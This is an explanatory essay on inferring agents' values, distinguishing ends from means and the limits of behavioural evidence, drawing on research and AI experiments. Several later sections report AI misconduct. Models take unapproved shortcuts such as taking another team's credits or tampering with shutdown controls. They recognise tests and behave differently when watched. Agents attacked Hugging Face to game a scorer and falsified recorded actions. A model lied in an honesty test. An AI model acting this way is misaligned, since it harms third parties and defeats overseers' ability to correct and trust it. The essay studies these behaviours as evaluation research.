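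Knox and colleagues assume instead that people prefer the clip with less "regret", which measures how far the decisions in it fell short of the best ones available. If the first car can no longer avoid the crash, its driver has a regret of 50, while the other driver has none, because a scrape was the best result still possible. The researchers proved that unlimited preferences based on regret would identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, which preferences based on total reward don't always do. The regret model also predicted real people's preferences better, but it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

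### Why any values can fit any behaviour

These methods all need a behavioural model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an investigator could infer without one. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the rewards into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. They assume the investigator already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

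They proved that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. This is true because a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is will also produce it from R.

Suppose a woman always drinks coffee at breakfast and takes the bus in the rain. Perhaps she loves tea and wet walks, but has a planner that leads to coffee and buses regardless. This explanation is absurd, but nothing she does could rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three trivial explanations that fit any agent. For this woman, they are:

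| Type of agent | Reward for coffee and the bus | Reward for tea and walking | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list of actions and ignores rewards |

The greedy agent gets a reward for doing whatever the woman does. The anti-greedy agent has the opposite rewards and always does what it likes least. Anyone can reverse any explanation in this way. For example, a chess player who wins every game may want to win and be very good at it, or may want to lose and be very bad at losing.

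Acting on the wrong explanation could lead to a large loss. Suppose a helper must decide for Anna whether to sell the house, knows nothing about her rewards, and measures them from −1 to 1. If the helper sells, selling may turn out to be worth −1 to her and keeping the house 1, a loss of 2 compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst-case average loss to 1, and no other plan does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function would make the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

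### Why simpler explanations are no better

Scientists often have many explanations for the same evidence and prefer the simplest. The sun could follow a hidden schedule on which it fails to rise next Tuesday, but a theory without the schedule is simpler. It seems natural to use simplicity to reject absurd planners too.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

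1. Any explanation that fits the agent already contains its policy, because applying the planner to the rewards produces the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for any of the three trivial explanations needs only the policy and a few short instructions, so these explanations are about as simple as possible.
3. A sensible explanation needs extra information about which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

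For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will offer more or less for goods depending on those digits, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include each effect's size. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million characters. The greedy explanation might take a hundred more characters, and a sensible one fifty thousand more. A preference for short programs would favour the greedy explanation.

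The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to disagreements about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree, or change their minds, about the rational choice in some well-known gambles. The correct explanation could still be simple despite these disagreements. But the investigator would then face an opposite explanation that is almost as simple, because reversing both the planner and the rewards takes only a short instruction.

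Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If only the rewards have to be simple, the indifferent agent does best, because its rewards are all 0. If only the planner has to be simple, the greedy agent does very well. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't exclude the trivial explanations either.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the sensible explanation and every other explanation took millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as applying a planner to rewards or reversing both, have short programs. Their result holds for every language that meets this condition, although there is no agreed general account of what makes a language reasonable. Choosing a language because it has short names for ordinary human wants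 would mean assuming what the investigator set out to discover.

### How people read one another

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that investigators need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong's *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes. Programmers may introduce such assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in their data.

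People seem to read one another's values every day, and often agree about them. A child can tell that a man running after a bus wants to catch it. In response to this objection, Armstrong and Mindermann say that their proof applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

This explains why people agree, but not why they should be right. The best defence of their shared assumptions is probably that people are built alike. Someone who has run for a bus knows what they wanted at the time, and the man would have to be very unusual to want the opposite. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that other people resemble the observer in the relevant ways, which would be much riskier to assume of an octopus or a language model.

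Successful predictions can confirm some of these assumptions. In practice nobody knows an agent's whole policy, and the greedy explanation only lists the woman's observed actions, so it can't predict what she will order in a new café. The explanation that she likes coffee does predict her order, but so does the explanation that she dislikes coffee and always orders what she likes least. Because both predict the same order, even perfect predictions could not favour one over the other.

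Evidence about how an agent makes its decisions might help separate its values from its false beliefs and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, and the player with the better cards wins the money. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is strong. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. The two explanations give her opposite values, but also different beliefs, so she calls in both.

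If Alice were a computer program, an investigator could read her code. One version of the code would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* a half. The investigator would still have to check that the number labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning, and a human brain has no such labels. Even so, the example shows that other evidence might identify values that behaviour can't, so the proof is no reason to conclude that Alice has no definite values.

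### An impatient agent

An investigator may have trouble even with an agent whose bias is well understood. Suppose an impatient agent divides every reward by 1 plus the number of days it has to wait. It can choose a reward of 60 on day 1 or 100 on day 2.

- On day 0, the 60 is worth 60/2 = 30 and the 100 is worth 100/3 = 33.3, so the agent prefers to wait for the 100.
- On day 1, the 60 is worth 60/1 = 60 and the 100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so the agent takes the 60.

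The agent has changed its mind, although it has learned nothing new and the rewards are the same. Psychologists and economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and many experiments suggest that it describes people better than discounting at a constant rate. Constant-rate discounting is the only kind that can never produce such reversals. For example, an agent that multiplies a reward by 0.7 for each day of waiting would value the 60 at 42 and the 100 at 49 on day 0. On day 1 it would value them at 60 and 70, so it would still wait.

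Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym membership to show that agents with this bias can behave in different ways. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30, with one step between each. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets for going home. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

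| Type of agent | How it deals with its changing preferences | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to its original plan | Buys a membership and exercises |
| Naive | Doesn't expect its preferences to change | Buys a membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Expects to give up and plans for it | Never buys a membership |

All three agents have the same rewards, but someone who watched the sophisticated agent walk past the gym might think it had no interest in getting fit.

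Knowing which type of agent this was and exactly how it discounted would help, but Skalse and Abate proved that it wouldn't be enough. Their proof covers versions of the three types that choose with some randomness, in almost any environment where an agent's actions affect which situations it reaches. For every reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour in the impatient agent but has different best actions for a patient one, unless both agents discount the next step by the same amount.

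For example, suppose an impatient agent, which values tomorrow's rewards at half as much as today's, can take a reward of 3 today or start a two-day course. On one account of its rewards, the course gives −4 today and 10 tomorrow, so the agent values it at −4 + 10/2 = 1. On another account, the course gives 1 today and nothing tomorrow, so the agent again values it at 1. The agent will therefore choose the course equally often whichever account is true.

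Suppose the investigator wants to know what the agent would do if it were more patient and gave tomorrow's rewards 90% of the weight of today's. On the first account, the course would be worth −4 + 9 = 5, so the agent should take it. On the other, it would still be worth 1, so the agent should take the 3. The investigator can't tell which account is right from the impatient agent's behaviour, no matter how long they watch.

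This result is about behaviour in a single environment. If somebody offered the agent the second day of the course on its own, its choice could reveal whether that day was worth anything to it. But even if the investigator identified the rewards, choices alone would not show that impatience is a mistake, because the agent on day 1 could insist that it really prefers the 60.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

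False beliefs can make an agent unpredictable even if the investigator knows what it wants and that it chooses well given its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. The AI correctly believes that treatment 0 works for 40% of its usual patients and treatment 1 for 60%. A hospital then wants to use it for patients taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the usual patients have.

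The AI's past behaviour fits at least two sets of beliefs about what the drug would do:

| Situation | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, on either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, on one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, on the other set | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. We can't tell from the record which beliefs this AI has, because it contains no evidence of how the other 60% of patients would respond if their blood pressure changed.

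Bellot and colleagues worked out when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the AI must believe that the advantage of treatment 1 for patients on the drug is at least

a + b − 1

where a is the share of usual patients who have the new blood pressure level and do well on treatment 1, and b is the share who have it and do badly on treatment 0. Here a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, so the result is −0.4. Because this is negative, the AI might think that treatment 1 is worse.

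Suppose instead that 90% of the usual patients had this blood pressure, and that, among them, treatment 1 worked for 90% and treatment 0 for 20%. Then a would be 0.81, b would be 0.72 and the result would be 0.53. The AI would have to think treatment 1 better, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. In general, an agent is more predictable in a new situation if that situation was common in the record. If the observer knows only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice from the record.

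These calculations also assume that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has its own idea of a good outcome, and the observer doesn't know how that relates to the measured outcome, its past behaviour gives no information about what it will choose in the new situation. If the two are closely related, its behaviour is still useful, but less so. For example, if the AI would count at least 90% of the outcomes measured as good as good, the minimum advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

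### Recovering values that researchers assigned

In some experiments, observers have recovered an agent's values from its behaviour almost perfectly. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters exploring a dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". The researchers call these outlooks "belief systems", although they are closer to values than to beliefs about facts.

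The researchers then trained other programs, called classifiers, to work out a character's motivation and moral outlook from how it played. They used 10,338 games containing about 1.2 million steps, and held some back for testing. The classifiers identified the motivation in 98% to 100% of test games. The best one identified the moral outlook in only 34.0%, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

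A character's motivation usually affects its actions in an obvious way. A character that wants wealth will pick up a heavy golden idol, while one in a hurry will leave it behind. But characters with different outlooks often do the same thing. A lawful good character may help a stranger out of duty, a neutral good one out of compassion, and a true neutral one to keep good and evil in balance. Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to identify, at 59.4%, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23.2%. Better classifiers might improve these results, since changing the type of classifier had already raised the overall figure from 24% to 34.0%.

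The success with motivations doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the researchers supplied the assumptions that the proof shows are needed. They chose the four possible motivations and labeled each character with its motivation during training. Without this help, a classifier could have sorted the games into groups, but it could not have determined whether the characters that collected treasure wanted it, or hated it and planned badly. If the researchers had swapped the labels "wealth" and "safety" throughout, the classifier would have learned the wrong labels just as easily.

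The classifiers also didn't transfer well from Llama to other models. When three other language models played the characters, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivations and between 11% and 22% for outlooks. Starace and Soule didn't retrain the classifiers on these models, so the values may be just as easy to recover from them with the right labels. But for a person like Ben, nobody has past choices labelled with the values that produced them.

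### When people's choices mislead

Economists have instead tried to identify the conditions in which people's choices are a poor guide to what they want. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. They list five warning signs. The examples here are only illustrations:

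- **Passive choice.** An employee stays in a pension scheme because leaving would mean filling in a form.
- **Complexity.** A borrower picks one of forty mortgages without understanding how they differ.
- **Limited personal experience.** A family chooses a care home for the first time.
- **Marketing by others.** A shopper buys what a salesperson recommends.
- **Choices over time.** A student puts off revising until the night before the exam.

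Selling their mother's house is a complicated decision, and neither Anna nor Ben has done anything like it before. They also have to weigh money now against many future summers. An investigator should therefore be careful about treating their votes as evidence of what they value.

Passive choices can be especially hard to interpret. In some countries people are organ donors unless they opt out, and in others they have to opt in, so a woman who never fills in the form is a donor only in the first kind. Her inaction fits several explanations. She may not have got round to the form. *Nudging to donate organs* describes others, in which she takes the default to be what experts recommend. She may have no settled preference and follow their advice, or she may truly prefer whatever the policy-makers prefer.

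*Behavioral Welfare Economics* adds that people may lack information, pay too little attention or be too optimistic. They may also fail to foresee how their tastes will change, like a keen meat-eater who later grows to love salad.

Treating a weakness as a value can leave people worse off. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommended one video a day to users who each had five preferences, such as for certain genres, and five weaknesses, such as for cliffhangers. When the service knew all ten and chose the video each user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of the videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else. When it chose the video that best matched their preferences, they finished only about 46% but ended up better off. Gorman and Armstrong had decided in advance which features were preferences and which were weaknesses, whereas a real service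 would have to find this out.

Beshears and colleagues suggest six kinds of evidence that could help separate people's values from their mistakes. An investigator can make people choose actively, look at what they choose after long experience, or combine many people's choices. The investigator can also ask people what they prefer, study the choices of well-informed people, or fit a statistical model that includes both preferences and biases. All of these rely on assumptions. For example, combining choices works only if people's errors tend to cancel out, and experience may change what people want as well as correct their mistakes.

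A person may also have no consistent preference to find. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that economists used to assume that people's preferences were complete, consistent and unaffected by irrelevant details, but experiments have shown that people's choices often violate these assumptions. Correcting for bias might uncover a consistent preference that someone had all along, or it might turn inconsistent choices into a neat ranking that the person never had.

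### The assumptions to declare

Since no record of behaviour is enough by itself, an investigator should say which assumptions turned the record into a conclusion about values. For Ben, these might be:

- **What he believes.** He thought that Anna wanted the house to herself in August, because he told a friend so at the time.
- **How he chooses.** He usually does what he thinks best, but puts off anything that involves paperwork.
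- **What counts as a mistake.** Putting off a booking that he later regrets missing is a mistake and doesn't show that he would rather stay at home.
- **Which values are possible.** He may care about his family, money, rest or his mother's memory, but he doesn't secretly want the opposite of everything he pursues.
- **What stays the same.** He will want roughly the same things from the house after the sale is settled as he does now.

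The investigator can then change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, Ben may still seem to care deeply about the summers when the investigator treats his delays as deliberate choices, in which case the conclusion doesn't depend on calling them mistakes. If it does depend on that, the investigator should tell Anna and Ben so and explain why putting off the booking was a mistake.

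## Separating ends from means

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) ask what an AI assistant that learns from Alice's choices should conclude when she picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them to be healthy, in which case the assistant would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

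Alice isn't making a mistake in either case, so correcting for her false beliefs and errors doesn't answer this question. She may also have both reasons, just as Anna may want a bakery both because she loves baking and because she wants to work for herself.

### How a small confusion can do great harm

Marklund and colleagues describe a simple model in which even slightly confusing a means with an end produces the worst possible result, though the mistake might seem harmless. For example, if Alice wants to be healthy and her assistant thinks she loves vegetables, she will at least eat well. Their model has an ordinary situation, an unpleasant means and a very good end.

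Suppose a woman loves a band that rarely plays. Her reward is 0 on an ordinary day, −1 on a day in the ticket queue and 100 on a concert day. On any ordinary day, there is a 1 in 100 chance that she can join a queue the next day. A day of queueing gets her into a concert the day after, and then she goes back to ordinary days. If she takes every chance, a full cycle lasts 102 days on average and brings her 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a day. If she instead stayed in the queue forever without going in, she would get −1 a day, the lowest average she could get.

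The value of a day includes both its reward and what it leads to. A queueing day is worth about 97 more than an ordinary day, because it brings 99 over two days, while two average days would bring about 2. A concert day is worth about 99 more. So the queue has almost as much value as the concert, although she hates queueing.

Now suppose her assistant's estimate of her rewards is slightly contaminated by value:

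estimated reward = 0.97 × reward + 0.03 × value

- for the queue, 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94
- for the concert, 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 99 = 99.97

On these estimates, a normal round yields a total reward of about 102 over 102 days, or 1 a day, while staying in the queue yields 1.94 a day. An assistant that maximised the estimated rewards would keep her in the queue for the rest of her life. Marklund and colleagues proved that this can happen however small the share of value is, as long as the end is good enough and occurs rarely enough.

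This confusion arises easily because people choose with the future in mind. Someone comparing two cars thinks about how well each will age. But the usual method of learning rewards from people's choices between short clips, which Knox and colleagues examined, assumes that people care only about the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people who think ahead compare single steps from the same starting point, this method will mistake value for reward completely, even with unlimited data, so the 3% in the example would become 100%.

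Something similar has happened in the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In another experiment, a program rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination learned to ride in circles around it.

The harm in the model arises only if the agent can't reach the end often but can repeat an unrewarding step towards it as often as it likes. Alice can be healthy every day, so an assistant that overrated vegetables would probably annoy her more than it hurt her. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many realistic settings, but their proof covers only the simple model. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned to value each time a patient resists washing their hands for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist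 could collect more reward by never moving on to harder exercises.

### Taking away the point of a means

An investigator can tell a means from an end by finding a situation where the suspected means no longer leads to the end and checking whether the agent still pursues the means. Yudkowsky's driver, who took the car keys out again after hearing that the chocolate was gone, had not wanted the keys for their own sake. Someone could offer Alice an ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables. If she takes it, she was probably eating vegetables for her health.

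Suppose an investigator watches a character in a maze and thinks it equally likely that the character wants keys for their own sake or only to open doors. While a locked door blocks the way out, the character has a 0.9 probability of fetching the key under either hypothesis, so watching it do so a hundred times would not change the odds.

The investigator then removes the door. If the key is an end, the character should still fetch it with a probability of 0.9. If the key is only a means, the probability falls to 0.1, which allows for occasional slips. If the character fetches the key, the probability that the key is an end becomes

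(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

If it does so again, the probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

The test works only if the agent knows that the means has become useless. Alice has to believe that the ice cream is healthy, and the character in the maze must not expect another locked door round the corner. Habit can also mislead the investigator. A man who started cycling to work to save money may keep cycling for months after a large pay rise, only because he hasn't thought about it.

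How a desire began doesn't determine whether it is an end now. Biologists often explain the desire to play by its indirect contribution to reproduction, but a child building a sandcastle isn't trying to reproduce. The man on the bicycle may likewise have come to love cycling for its own sake.

The same kind of test can show how an agent's behaviour is supposed to work. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door open. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably wasn't thinking about what its owner believed.

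### Keys without doors

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very like the one with the maze. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

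A rate of 17% is far below what we would expect if keys were an end in themselves for the model. But the key did affect its behaviour, since 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the researchers removed the key.

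This suggests a third hypothesis, that keys distract the model. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress the association when a key is useless. They tested only one model, in a very simple world, but any agent could be distracted into taking something it doesn't want, as a person might pick up a leaflet on the way out of a shop.

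Leaving out distraction would make the investigator of the maze overconfident. Suppose a distractible character picks up a useless key with a probability of 0.6 if it lies beside the path, but only 0.1 if fetching it takes a long detour. The three hypotheses then predict these probabilities of fetching the key:

| Situation | Key as end | Key as means | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
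| No door, key beside the path | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| No door, key a long way off | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all three explanations start out equally likely and the character twice picks up a useless key beside its path, the probability that the key is an end is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.36), or about 0.69 instead of 0.99. The investigator should then move the key to a distant corner. If the character makes the detour, that probability rises to about 0.95. If it doesn't, distraction becomes the most likely explanation, at about 0.78. The grid with two equal paths could not provide this evidence, because the model could pick up the key there without a detour.

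### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) applied a similar method to more realistic work. It gave ten language models seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a team was about to run out of money for its cloud services. The model could scale the services back and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved tampering with a machine's shutdown controls.

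The researchers wrote eight versions of each job, and every model attempted every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Four of the versions matter most here:

| Is the shortcut allowed? | Does it help with the job? | Can the official procedure succeed? | Shortcut taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.9% |
| No | Yes | No | 17.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.1% |
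| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5% |

Blocking the official procedure made the shortcut necessary and raised its rate of use by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical did not change that rate.

The last two rows correspond to the maze with and without its door. The shortcut was allowed in both, but in one it no longer helped with the job, and the rate at which the models took it fell by 7.6 points to almost zero. If the models had wanted other teams' credits for their own sake, we would expect them to have kept taking the credits, since nobody had forbidden it. The transcripts also suggest that the shortcut was a means. The researchers found 83 cases in which a model had clearly taken it to get the job done, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official procedure first.

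These averages cover models that behaved very differently. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When the official procedure for the cloud budget was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

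The experiment suggests that the shortcut was a means to finishing the job, but finishing the job may itself be a means to something else. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what the models did, not the goals behind it.

### Why good behaviour reveals little

An assistant that cares about its users, one that only wants praise, and one that wants to stay in use until it can make paperclips all have a reason to do their jobs well. Bostrom's point that some means serve almost any end applies to good work as much as to saving money. If all three assistants would answer ordinary questions equally well, an investigator can't tell them apart by collecting more of those answers.

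The investigator needs a situation in which good work no longer leads to praise or continued use, such as a job whose results nobody will ever check. But the assistant has to believe that nobody will check, and an assistant that wants praise has good reason to doubt it.

Suppose a caring assistant gives a helpful answer with probability 0.98 whether or not anyone is watching. An approval-seeking assistant does the same when it thinks somebody is watching, but its probability falls to 0.3 when it thinks nobody is. If an assistant is equally likely at the start to be either kind, and it is sure that it is alone, ten helpful answers in a row favour the caring kind by more than 100,000 to 1. But if an approval-seeking assistant recognises nine tests out of ten, it gives a helpful answer with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.912, and the same ten answers favour the caring kind by only about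 2 to 1.

Current models can often recognise a test if asked. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions from MASK, a set of honesty tests, and asked what job their author probably had. It often guessed an AI safety researcher, but rarely did so for instructions written by real businesses and developers. The model might not have been suspicious without the question. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that a model suspected a test, and in ten of these it didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini model wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Nobody knows how many models suspected a test without writing it down.

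A model may also respond to a test as if it were writing fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It may have been trying to write a convincing scene. If so, the lie is poor evidence that it has a goal of deceiving people.

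### Looking inside the agent

If tests of behaviour can't separate two possible ends, evidence from inside the agent might. Smith and colleagues point out that people can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because they already know it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate. With language models, people are often unsure of both beliefs and desires. If an investigator could read a model's beliefs from its internal workings, the investigator could learn more from its actions about what it wants.

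Arghal and colleagues tried to do this with the model in the grid. They trained a small program, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. More than half of the model's apparent failures to pursue its goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were.

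The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% of moves compared with 82.5%), so the probe probably introduced some of the errors in the reconstruction. In preliminary tests, the researchers altered the model's internal activity at the points the probe had used, one layer at a time, and the model's moves didn't change. They haven't yet shown that the model relies on the information the probe found.

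Other researchers have looked for hidden aims directly. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which teams with different kinds of access to a model searched for an objective its makers had hidden in it. *AuditBench* (2026) applies the idea to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator, itself a language model, examined each model with various tools and then guessed its behaviour. It succeeded most often with tools that helped it question the model from outside. Tools for examining a model's internal workings were useful mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, and these models were also the easiest to audit.

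Better tools for examining models may change this result. A harder problem is that finding a planted behaviour doesn't necessarily mean finding an end. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary training of this kind shapes what a model does, and that a model trained to misbehave on a certain cue may have acquired only a reflex.

An agent may have no part that contains its ends. In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values*, tsvibt (2022) imagines an agent with its utility function in a box. Someone could open the box to read the agent's values, or change its contents to change them. Humans have many inborn mechanisms that influence behaviour, but no component that clearly constitutes their values. tsvibt adds that a description of an agent's values can be good enough for someone who wants to help the agent, even if it doesn't show what fixed those values or whether they will last.

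Smith and colleagues make a related point about chess programs. A program might often move one piece out of the way so that another can attack, and an opponent could learn to expect this. But the program may contain nothing that represents this kind of attack, because it finds each move separately by searching through possible positions. Similarly, Alice's concern for health might show up reliably in what she would choose, even if an investigator could not locate it in any single part of her brain.

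An end may also have no exact content. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a man who has left his keycard at home. He may believe that it is on the bed, somewhere in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, or he may have no belief that specific. They argue that several descriptions may predict his behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about which is correct. Their argument depends on the view that having a belief is largely a matter of behaving as the belief would predict. Some philosophers instead think that a belief requires a mental representation.

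Alice's wish to be healthy may be just as inexact. She may want to live long, to feel fit or to avoid hospitals, and the same dinner may serve all three aims. A new choice could help show which she wants, such as whether to accept a treatment that would add two years to her life but leave her tired. If she would have no settled response even to that, her wish itself is vague, not just the evidence about it. This difficulty is milder than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, where the competing explanations give an agent opposite values. An investigator can help Alice eat well without knowing exactly what she means by health.

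### Reasons that agents write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can search these records for motives. One such investigation followed an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack. People might assume the agents wanted to steal the answers to the exercises.

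METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in a summary with the same title that this was the most common reason they gave for joining. He adds that they wanted the information to trick or tamper with the scorer. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular exercises or obtaining credentials the group could use.

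The agents' circumstances support this account. Many were already confident that their exercises were impossible, so it was pointless to look for a legitimate solution. They had also found a way to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had produced them, so information about the scorer was still useful to them.

The agents' purpose in fooling the scorer is less clear. Each agent may have wanted to pass its own exercise, but some ran experiments that could have made them fail, so that other agents could learn from the result. A few of these had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Another agent prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work, because it decided the risk to its own result was too great. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents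 to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped one another. The investigation did not cover the effects of training, so it doesn't show whether helping the group was an end, a means or a habit.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. Agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious tests.

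The agents' written reasoning is probably better evidence than the recorded actions they tried to falsify. They showed no interest in altering their reasoning and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. An agent has less reason to write something misleading if it doesn't expect anyone to act on it. But a sincere explanation can still be wrong, as the stocking shoppers' explanations were. Smith and colleagues regard written reasoning as useful evidence about current models, but warn that it doesn't always reflect what produced the behaviour. More capable models might also learn to conceal some of their reasoning, or might not need to write it down at all.

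### When the difference matters

An investigator doesn't always have to separate an agent's ends from its means. If every available option provides both or neither, the agent should choose the same action whichever one it values for its own sake. Suppose the family can meet in the summer only if Ben and Anna keep their mother's house. Ben should then vote to keep it whether he wants the house for its own sake or only for the gatherings.

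The difference matters if his share of the sale would pay for a large cottage every August. If the house is only a means, selling it might give Ben everything he wants and also give Anna her bakery. The investigator could suggest that the family rent the cottage for one summer before anyone votes. If Ben enjoys it as much as the summers at the house, that is good evidence that he mainly wants the gatherings. If he is miserable, he may want the house itself or the memories of his mother that go with it, or he may just need more than one summer to get used to the cottage.

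## Settling values that conflict or are unfinished

Suppose the summer in the cottage shows that Ben wants both the family gatherings and the house itself. He also wishes he were less attached to the past, and suspects that his love of the house is part of that attachment. The investigator now knows Ben's ends, but they conflict, and Ben has never decided how much each matters.

This difficulty would not arise for a simple machine. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip maximiser with a "utility function slot", much like the box in tsvibt's example, where its makers wrote the instruction to maximise paperclips. This instruction makes it true that the machine values paperclips, and its behaviour is only evidence of that. Engineers could find out what the machine values by reading the instruction, without needing to improve the machine first.

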